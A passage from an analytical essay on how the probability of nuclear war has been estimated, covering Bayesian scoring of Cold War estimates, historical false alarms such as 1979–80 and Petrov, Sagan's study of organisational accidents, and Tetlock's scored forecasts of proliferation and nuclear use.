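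This is a good reply for changes that weaken one link without affecting anything else. It helps less with measures like SAC's airborne bomber patrols, which guarded against one route to war but opened another. Suppose high alert, with missiles ready for immediate launch, cuts the chance of deliberate war by a fifth and raises the chance of inadvertent war by half. High alert then makes war less likely overall only if, without it, deliberate war is more than two and a half times as likely as inadvertent war. A government can apply this test without knowing either probability, but it needs to know their ratio. Deliberate war depends on politics and inadvertent war largely on equipment and procedure, so specialists in one are badly placed to compare it with the other.

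Baum and colleagues' 2018 model is the most complete attempt to map the routes to nuclear war. It has fourteen connected scenarios in two main branches, one in which a government decides to strike first and one in which it strikes first believing that it is retaliating. The scenarios begin with crises, conventional wars, equipment faults, human errors, military exercises that look like attacks, and nuclear explosions that are not acts of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. Researchers can add missing scenarios to the model.

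They also dealt with dependence more directly than a simple chain does. In their account, a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons rises and falls with events, and the state attacks only if that inclination crosses a threshold. A severe crisis raises the inclination, so a false alarm is more likely to push it over the threshold. The threshold also varies with the leaders in office and the weapons available. A cautious president may have a high threshold, but if he faces a worse provocation, the risk could still be greater than under a more aggressive president.

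Baum and colleagues then compiled sixty historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war and matched them to the scenarios. They declined to give a probability, which would have required judging how close each incident came to war. Specialists disagree about that. Some think many incidents came very close, and others think none has since 1945. Baum and colleagues wrote that any estimate at that stage would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite mistaken.

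They had also searched the literature for earlier attempts to model or quantify the probability of nuclear war, and listed only nine studies from seven decades, omitting the 1986 study by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott.

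## What the absence of nuclear war shows about the estimates

Baum and colleagues had sixty incidents but no agreed way to judge how close any of them came to war. It is clear, however, that no country used a nuclear weapon against another after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. People who had given low estimates could take this as proof they were right, while those who had given high ones could say the world had been lucky. To judge between them, we need to know how likely the Cold War was to pass without nuclear war under each estimate.

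### Scoring the published figures

If an annual probability p from ajj's compilation had held throughout the 38 years from 1953 to 1991, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over that period would have been (1 − p)^38.

| Annual probability | Who gave it | Chance of no war in 38 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hirshleifer, 1953 | 2% |
| 2% | Office of Civil Defense, 1970, mean | 46% |
| 1% | RAND, early 1960s; Joint Chiefs, 1970, mean | 68% |
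| 0.5% | Joint Chiefs, 1970, median | 83% |
| 0.1% | FEMA, 1983 | 96% |

This is a simplification, because these people were not trying to give one figure for the whole Cold War. Hirshleifer was writing during the Korean War, and by the time FEMA's guide came out, 30 of the 38 years had passed.

The last column does not give the chance that each estimate was right. It lets us compare one estimate with another, by dividing the chance of peace under the first by the chance of peace under the second. The result is called a likelihood ratio, and it is the multiplier in Bayes' rule. For 1% a year against 10%, it is

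68.26% / 1.825% ≈ 37

For 0.1% a year against 1%, it is

96.27% / 68.26% ≈ 1.4

So the record is strong evidence against a steady 10% a year, but it barely helps in choosing between 1% and 0.1%. Someone who in 1953 thought 10%, 1% and 0.1% equally plausible should by 1991 have given them weights of about 1%, 41% and 58%. It would take about 400 years without nuclear war to provide evidence for 0.1% over 1% as strong as the existing evidence for 1% over 10%. The record is only about 1.5 times as likely if nuclear war was impossible as it is if the probability was 1% a year. It is consistent with both Waltz's claim that the probability approached zero and the consensus at RAND.

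The record also sets a ceiling on the annual probability. If we reject any steady risk that would have given less than a 5% chance of 38 peaceful years, the highest we can accept is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 7.6%

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. It excludes Hirshleifer's figure but not the other four, the highest of which is twenty times the lowest. There is no matching lower bound, because any number of years without nuclear war is consistent with a risk of zero.

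Even Hirshleifer's figure may be defensible. If he meant it only for a year of heightened risk such as 1953, it implied a 90% chance of peace that year, so the peaceful outcome is only weak evidence against it. When the risk changes from year to year, we can test only the cumulative probability against the record. The bound then gives us reason to doubt any account of the Cold War that makes nuclear war more than 95% likely, but few people have proposed one. Lundgren's estimate of more than 50% over sixty-six years could easily be right. The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis likewise favours Bundy's 1% over Kennedy's 50% by only about two to one.

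Hellman rejects annual probabilities of both 10% and 0.1%, but he uses the absence of nuclear war as evidence only against the first. He calculates that at 10% a year, the chance of avoiding a major nuclear war for sixty years was only one in four hundred. His case against 0.1% depends on how dangerous he thinks the Cuban missile crisis was. He expects ten to twenty similar crises in a thousand years and thinks it imprudent to assume that we would survive them all.

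Counting the bombing of Japan as a nuclear war does not help much in estimating the probability. Luisa Rodriguez notes in an essay for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019) that one nuclear war in 74 years gives a rate of about 1.4% a year. But she puts little trust in this figure, mainly because the United States had no retaliation to fear in 1945.

### Only survivors can look back

Some writers doubt that the peaceful record deserves even this much weight, because of observer selection. If a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count the years since 1953, so anyone who looks back must find that no such war took place, whether the risk was 10% a year or 0.1%. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), a paper about why we see no alien civilisations, applies this problem to our survival of the Cold War and warns that our vantage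 point is biased.

The objection matters only for wars that would leave few survivors, since the survivors of a war that killed a hundred million people would know it had happened. A study of war deaths in Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) therefore treats the bias as negligible only before 1960, when hardly any conflict could have affected all of humanity.

One way to measure the effect is to weight each possible history by the share of people left alive to look back on it. If half of humanity would have survived a nuclear war, the record favours 1% a year over 10% by 23 to 1 instead of 37 to 1. The ratio falls to 6 to 1 if a tenth would have survived, and to about 1.5 to 1 if a hundredth would have. If nobody would have survived, the record favours neither estimate.

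The main reply comes from an example that the philosopher John Leslie made famous. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He could not have observed any other result, but he would be foolish to conclude that there was nothing to explain. He was much more likely to survive if the marksmen meant to miss, so his survival is evidence that they did. Similarly, somebody in 1953 could have estimated her chance of being alive in 1991. That chance depended on the risk of war, so her survival should affect her estimate of that risk. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reasoning applies to people born later, who could not have made such a prediction.

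Smaller events mostly avoid this difficulty, because an accidental detonation, or a war that ended after a few weapons were used, would have left plenty of witnesses. If the danger had been as high as 10% a year, we might expect at least one such event in 38 years, but there were none.

### What a close call adds

The years without war may contain more information than their number alone. Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that has so far always landed on tails, meaning no war. He suggests also looking at how the coin fell. A close call is like a coin that wobbled on its edge before landing, which would be more worrying than one that dropped flat.

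It is not obvious which way they should move an estimate. Each one shows that something dangerous happened, and also that it stopped short of war. Suppose an analyst begins with a belief worth as much as having seen one war in a hundred incidents, and then learns of some number of incidents between 1953 and 1991, none of which led to war. Updating as Madansky did for accidents with bombs gives these results:

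| Incidents in 38 years | Chance that the next one leads to war | Annual probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96% | 0.10% |
| 40 | 0.71% | 0.75% |
| 400 | 0.20% | 2.1% |

The more incidents she finds, the safer each one looks, because the safeguards have held more often. Her estimate of the total risk still rises, because there were more occasions when they might have failed, but it stays below one war in 38 years, or 2.6% a year, however many incidents come to light.

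This example treats all incidents as equally dangerous, which they were not. In a 2013 study that took the record of false alarms into account, Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual probability of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia at 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The top of that range is 350 times the bottom and near the upper limit already inferred from the absence of war. Narrowing the range would require knowing how close particular alarms came to causing a launch.

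### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The best records come from the American warning system. Officers dealt with a suspicious signal in up to three stages. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what they could see. If the commander of NORAD thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would include the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences over the eighteen months to June 1980 in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

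| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a missile launch. The Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. On 15 March 1980 the cause was real missiles that the Soviets had fired in a training exercise.

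On 9 November 1979, test data got into NORAD's live computer, and screens showed a mass attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of secret memos to President Jimmy Carter, gave the official explanation. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that officers had noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. A conference decided in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but no nuclear-armed aircraft did. Brown concluded that the systems had "worked as designed".

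Other accounts are more alarming. UPI (2019) called the mistake "nearly catastrophic". Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, which Brown's memo contradicts. But a later release by the National Security Archive conflicts with Brown's account. According to that release, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way, though by Brown's account officers had by then known for at least two minutes that there was no attack.

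The alarm of 3 June 1980 can support opposite conclusions. At 2:26 a.m., a display at SAC's headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. A computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. These messages normally reported zero missiles, as a test of the line, but the failed chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

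Hart and Goldwater thought the safeguards had worked. Officers saw that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and that different command posts were receiving different numbers. Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The crews had only prepared to escape an attack, and many more steps were required before they could launch one. The senators wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war.

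Yet two of the three clues that the alarm was false came from the way the chip happened to fail. If the fault had sent the same plausible attack to every command post, officers would have had only the third clue, that the sensors had detected nothing. NORAD could not see what it was transmitting, and SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault to find it, and the crews ran to their aircraft again. In 1985 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

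Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different estimates because they encourage different guesses about what would have happened if, for example, a more convincing fault had occurred during a crisis. The incident is good evidence that one broken chip would not start a war on an ordinary night in June, but much weaker evidence about what could happen during a crisis like that of October 1962.

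### Petrov and Able Archer

On 26 September 1983, when relations between the superpowers were worse than they had been for years, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

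The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), names Petrov as one of the people without whom a global nuclear war might already have happened. He points out that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol and reported an attack. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors and the Soviet leader would still have had to believe the report and order a launch within minutes, while their radars showed nothing. How much Petrov lowered the risk by not reporting an attack depends on what they would have done if he had.

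Able Archer, the NATO exercise in which officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons, took place six weeks later. The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than it had in earlier years. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes an account by Leonard Perroots, then a senior American intelligence officer in Europe. Soviet aircraft in East Germany stopped flying for a week, and on 9 November photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert at a base there.

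Official opinion about the exercise changed with the evidence. In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board reviewed the matter and disagreed. Its report stayed secret until 2015, when History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* reported that the war scare had been real. Some historians, including Simon Miles, still think others have greatly exaggerated the danger.

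The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Armed fighters on air defence alert are good evidence that some Soviet commanders feared an attack, but not that Moscow was about to launch one. A frightened government may strike first, as Schelling argued, but it may also wait and take precautions, which is what the Soviet government did.

### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to interpret such incidents more systematically by comparing two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can avoid almost all serious accidents if it puts safety first, trains people well, learns from mistakes and has backups for anything that might fail. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, some systems are so complicated,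 and their parts affect one another so quickly, that serious accidents will eventually happen whatever the managers do. The American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because their safety record looked so good.

Sagan used declassified files and interviews to investigate that record, and found many dangerous incidents, several during the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at neighbouring bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots thought war had begun, and an officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

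Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The predicted moment of impact passed without an explosion.

These cases support two of Sagan's main findings. Safety devices can create dangers of their own, as the sabotage alarm did at Volk Field. Organisations also learn less from their mistakes than they should, partly because people who report a failure may be blamed for it. Simulated attacks caused confusion in the warning system in 1962 and again in 1979. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, and that the risk of accidental war, though probably low, was higher than most people had believed.

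Someone who trusts the safeguards can answer that the fighters stayed on the ground and nobody fired at Cuba. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found some support for this view in the list Baum and colleagues compiled. In 1960, for example, the rising moon caused a radar system to report a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Officers saw that no other system confirmed the attack, and several later false alarms ended in much the same way. Rodriguez considers this pattern very weak evidence that the safeguards are reliable.

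Sagan's method could show that safeguards sometimes fail in ways their designers never imagined, but not how often they would all fail together. He looked for failures, so he wrote little about the thousands of signals that officers handled without difficulty. His evidence is therefore more useful for refuting claims of near-perfect safety than for supporting any particular probability. It also omits anything missing from the files, and the Soviet files are much less open than the American ones.

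Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report written with three colleagues for the London institute Chatham House, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky. The Cambridge research centre CRASSH's *less hollywood more car crash* takes a position between his and Tertrais's. It treats near misses as a regular product of the nuclear system, but considers any one of them quite unlikely to grow into a war. Even if that is right, the total risk depends on how many near misses there are, as the example with 400 incidents showed.

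Scouras thinks that close calls are an essential guide to how a war might start, but that it is hard to generalise from a few very different cases, and that historians often interpret them differently. There is little direct evidence of what historians as a group believe. History News Network's *Surveying Cold War Historians on the Likelihood of Nuclear War* reports what six Cold War historians told a journalist after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Four said that the present was less dangerous than the Cold War's most hazardous moments, one that it was equally dangerous in different ways, and one that it was more dangerous.

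Six people are too few to represent a profession. Even if the journalist had picked them at random, agreement among four of the six would be compatible with anywhere from 22% to 96% of historians sharing their view. The journalist also did not ask for the odds of nuclear war in any Cold War year, so the survey cannot help us choose between 1% and 0.1%. It does suggest that historians can still regard the Cuban crisis as very dangerous even though they know how it ended.

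In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a group of forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and thought the annual risk during the Cold War had been similar. At that rate, the chance of 38 years without such a war was 88%. This estimate need not conflict with the historians' answers, because an average Cold War year was much safer than 1962.

### Assurances that did not survive the archives

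The newly opened files cast more doubt on official assurances than on any of the published probabilities. Less than three years before the bomber broke up over Goldsboro, Eisenhower's briefing officer had called the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion almost zero. A declassified report on that accident found that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". In another document, McNamara says the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

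Brown's assurances about the warning system proved little more reliable. In November 1979 he told Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. He may have been right about that mistake, but within seven months the faulty chip had caused the same kind of alarm in a different way. A State Department official had already written, in a memo of 16 November 1979 released by the National Security Archive, that such false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the "complacency" with which people handled them. He also asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union.

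By the summer of 1980, Brown was telling Carter that the situation was very serious. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes him advising Carter to be prepared for another false alert and expressing confidence that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. According to Time, he also assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data.

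The first part of Brown's advice to the president was sound. In 1981 the GAO expected the repairs to prevent errors like those of 1979 and 1980, but four years later it found that false events were still occurring. The second part was that there was no chance of disaster, which Brown could not have known. Officers had dealt with 147 possible threats in eighteen months without disaster, but if all such alarms were equally dangerous, that record was compatible with a risk of up to 2% for each one. Brown had good reasons to think the true risk was far lower, since so many people would have had to make the same mistake, but those reasons did not show that it was zero.

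The strategists' claim to expertise may also be somewhat weaker, though the evidence here is mostly opinion. Tegmark guesses that a nuclear war would most likely begin by accident, and the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause of nuclear escalation in 2022. If the same was true during the Cold War, studies that concentrated on a Soviet surprise attack focused on one of the less likely causes. The strategists' call for forces that could survive an attack was still useful because, as Schelling had argued, such forces also made false alarms less dangerous.

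## How predictions that could be checked turned out

The absence of nuclear war is evidence against only the highest estimates of its probability, so we can learn little from it about who judged the danger well. But we can check forecasts that had a deadline, and predictions of things that happened in some countries and not in others.

### The Harvard–MIT panel

In December 1974 five members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control spoke to about eighty people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were Doty, Rathjens, Schelling, the physicist Richard Garwin and George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bombs and later advised Eisenhower on science. Together they knew more about the composite question than any one profession did. Burns reported in *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War* that they thought nuclear war likely within 25 years unless the superpowers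 abandoned the arms race and promoted non-proliferation worldwide.

Harvard Magazine published a symposium by the same five people the following November. Time reported that they thought some nuclear wars were likely before the end of the century. Schelling expected that in 1999 the world would regulate nuclear weapons no better than it could control cheap handguns or heroin in the 1970s.

No nuclear war occurred. If "likely" meant 60%, the panel had given that outcome a 40% chance, while someone who put the risk of war at 10% would have given it a 90% chance, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by only 2.25 to 1. The panel could also argue that its forecast depended on the arms race continuing, and the superpowers did eventually cut their arsenals. But they kept adding warheads until the late 1980s, so the arms race continued for about half of the 25 years without a nuclear war.

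The panel's five members came from several disciplines but made the same mistake. They had discussed the subject together in the same seminar, so their judgements were not independent. By the time Schelling recalled Snow's failed forecast in his 2005 Nobel lecture, his own panel's deadline had also passed, although the panel had claimed much less than certainty.

### How many countries would get the bomb

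Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb were easier to check, because a nuclear test is hard to hide. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. By 1975 there were seven, since China and India had tested bombs and Israel had built weapons without announcing it.

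Such forecasts went wrong mainly because many governments that could have built a bomb decided not to. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil all abandoned their programmes. A physicist could say which countries had the reactors and the trained people, but whether a government wanted the bomb depended on its enemies, its allies and its domestic politics.

Lists of particular countries did little better. In 1981, The Harvard Crimson's *prevention when there is no cure* named Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Argentina as "waiting in the wings". Only Pakistan later tested a weapon, and the list omitted North Korea, which did so in 2006. The phrase is hard to score because it gave no date or probability. Governments also acted on such fears, which makes the predictions harder to judge. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and Iraq might have come closer to a bomb if nobody had worried about it. The same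 problem applies to Kennedy's warning, because the superpowers later sponsored the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that opened for signature in 1968.

### Kistiakowsky on Soviet strength

Kistiakowsky argued in The New York Review of Books in March 1979 that officials had repeatedly exaggerated what the Soviet Union could do. The Senate was then about to consider a new arms treaty that he supported.

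| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 1957 a White House panel predicted as many as 150 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1959 | The Soviets had at most half a dozen by the end of 1960, and those hardly worked |
| In the late 1960s most of the Pentagon thought the Tallinn system, a large Soviet defence network, could stop missiles | It was a defence against aircraft |
| In 1969 the defense secretary and his research chief said the SS-9 carried warheads that could each hit a separate target | The Soviets first tested such warheads in 1973 and deployed them in 1975 |

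Some specialists with access to secret evidence got these questions right at the time. CIA analysts gradually concluded that Tallinn was an air-defence system, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency insisted it was more than that. Many intelligence experts also thought the SS-9's three warheads fell together, like buckshot. The Pentagon wanted new weapons to counter the threats it described, which may have influenced how it read the evidence.

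The SS-9 error affected the Safeguard dispute. In 1969 the Pentagon's research chief told senators that SS-9s might destroy all but about fifty Minutemen in the mid-1970s, a figure close to Wohlstetter's. The professional society that investigated the dispute could check Wohlstetter's arithmetic but not whether the Soviets would build the force he assumed. By 1976 the Soviets had begun replacing the SS-9 with a newer missile.

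The intelligence agencies estimated both a probable course of events and a "worst case", and Kistiakowsky argued that officials treated the worst case as if it were the probable one. His argument that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the worst case was weaker. If the estimates were sound, the Soviets should have exceeded the probable figure about half the time and the worst case only rarely, so staying below the worst case most of the time is no sign of exaggeration.

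He also conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the Soviet missile buildup for several years. From 1967 to 1969 the Soviets built more than 250 missile silos a year. Wohlstetter argued that underestimates were the rule. Each man could find support for his view, depending on which weapons and years he chose. Neither kind of error translates directly into a probability of war, because a government much weaker than its enemy fears can still enter a war by accident, and one stronger than its enemy believes can remain cautious.

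### Why Tetlock began to keep score

In 1984 Tetlock, then a young psychologist at Berkeley, joined the National Research Council's committee on preventing nuclear war. He later recalled that the doves among the specialists he met feared Reagan's pressure was strengthening the hardliners in Moscow, while the hawks thought the Soviet system could not reform itself and that only firmness would contain it. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and soon began political reforms and serious arms negotiations, which hardly anyone on either side had predicted.

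Doves later said that a failing economy and a new generation of leaders had produced Gorbachev, and that Reagan had only got in the way. Hawks said that Reagan's military build-up had left Moscow no choice. Though Gorbachev had surprised both sides, few people on either decided that they had been wrong, and Tetlock suspected that they would have explained the opposite outcome just as easily. He decided to ask experts for probabilities of clearly defined events and wait to see what happened.

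He graded such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Most of the early forecasts Tetlock collected covered one to five years. Experts had trouble beating either specialists from other fields or a simple rule that assumed past rates would continue. Newspapers and politicians often repeated a harsher version of this finding, that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues call this an exaggeration.

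### Proliferation and borders

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he and his colleagues scored in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation. Of the 34 participants in 1997, eleven specialized in proliferation and nine in borders and secession, including some who specialized in both. Specialists in 1997 had to have written on their subject. The others were well-educated people interested in world affairs.

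Each group judged 21 candidates, including Iran, Japan and Brazil. They estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out at least one verifiable test within five, ten and 25 years. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. In 1997 the participants also answered forty questions about whether borders would change or regions break away, and nine of those changes occurred within 25 years.

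The table gives the average Brier scores. The "base rate" column shows the score from giving every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of candidates that later changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the base-rate score was an achievement.

| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
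| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave the countries that did so within 25 years an average chance of 72% and those that did not 9%, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists did no better at predicting border changes. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of 37%, and non-specialists gave them 41%.

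One participant's reasoning in 1997 helps explain the result on nuclear weapons. The participant began with "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", then singled out South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions may be enough for good forecasts of this kind, such as whether a government has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is at risk, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. The requirements for building a bomb are also better understood than the causes of secession.

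To check whether the specialists had been lucky, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had obtained the bomb. The specialists' lead grew slightly. When the researchers assumed an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya got the bomb as well, the lead shrank a little but remained.

Still, the result depends on three countries. The researchers scored Pakistan and North Korea in both years and at several time horizons, so there were far fewer separate events than forecasts. Most participants finished all the countries in about an hour. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance to do well, and they describe their evidence as "wobbly".

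### The forecasts of nuclear use

In 1997 the 34 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, against a military or civilian target. Each annual figure in the table is the constant yearly risk that would produce that group's average estimate. These figures are rough because an average can combine very different views.

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others | Annual risk, specialists | Annual risk, others |
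|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The groups disagreed about the next decade but hardly at all about the next century. Chance was unlikely to explain the gap at ten years but could easily explain the gap at 25 years.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the following 25 years, so the specialists scored better. This is much weaker evidence of skill than their record on proliferation, where they had to tell the countries that would build a bomb from those that would not. The forecasts of nuclear use asked for only one probability per period, and the lowest estimate scored best because no weapon was used, so a participant who thought nuclear use was impossible would have had a perfect score.

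Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the forecasters would have scored if war had come between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score on the ten- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. The gap would have been wider under logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens. If an event happens, the penalty is 2.3 points for a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance and 4.6 for one who gave it a 1% chance. The researchers recommend this rule for catastrophes because it discourages forecasters from dismissing them.

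Participants' views on deterrence predicted their forecasts better than their expertise did. Those who thought deterrence fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear use and counted more occasions when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear. The correlation between thinking deterrence fragile and forecasting nuclear use rose with the length of the forecast, from 0.55 for ten years to 0.77 for 100 years, where 1 would be a perfect match. Specialists and non-specialists had almost the same average view of how fragile deterrence was, which may be why their 100-year forecasts were so close. Participants' forecasts of proliferation had almost no connection with their forecasts of nuclear use.

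The scale made small probabilities especially hard to express. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to answer zero if they thought the chance was nearer zero than 10%. Someone who believed the chance was 4% and someone who believed it was one in a million would therefore both have answered zero. The published average and spread are consistent with about half the specialists answering 10% and the rest zero.

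Even a perfect scale would not have removed the main difficulty, because the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show how likely one was. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk between 1997 and 2022 could have been 5% a year, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

### Specialists and skilled forecasters today

From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped run a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence research agency. The most accurate participants, whom he called superforecasters, outperformed experts and intelligence analysts. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions whose answers were known within one to six months. Researchers have since asked whether superforecasters and nuclear specialists give similar answers about nuclear war.

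For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers held three one-day workshops in 2024 with 36 people, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Every crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would rise through five further levels:

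1. A hundred more people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with nuclear weapons.

A crisis could also skip levels. In one crisis with China, the highest estimate implied a chance of about 1 in 11 of reaching the last level, an attack on an American state. The lowest implied a chance a hundred billion billion times smaller.

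Multiplication accounts for part of this. A participant who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while 1% per step gives one in ten billion. The researchers regard those two answers as meaningfully different, but they think there is probably no real difference between one in ten billion and one in a million billion, since both amount to saying that it won't happen. Participants also disagreed about the most likely path to the last level. Each typically thought one path accounted for 70 to 75% of the risk of reaching it, but in every crisis different participants chose at least five different paths as the most likely.

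A participant's field had no relationship to their estimates. Because the crises were imaginary, the exercise could measure agreement but not accuracy. Some participants struggled with conditional probability, and the researchers regretted giving each workshop a different pair of countries, which made the results hard to compare. Estimates have also varied widely outside this exercise. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month, and their highest answer was about four million times their lowest.

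The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger survey, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked respondents for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
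| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over the period, the specialists' median is about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. Most Cold War estimates were higher, but they usually covered any nuclear war, including wars that killed fewer people. Specialists had also been more pessimistic than superforecasters in a 2022 tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

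It is not obvious why specialists and superforecasters differed. They did not disagree significantly about whether deterrence was fragile. Specialists may exaggerate the importance of their subject, but the survey provided only limited evidence of this. Those who chose to answer questions about the Korean peninsula thought it a more likely source of catastrophe than other specialists did, but those who chose Russia, China or South Asia did not differ significantly from their colleagues. Superforecasters spent about 13 hours on the surveys, compared with 7.5 for specialists, but they had earned their reputation on questions that were much easier to check.

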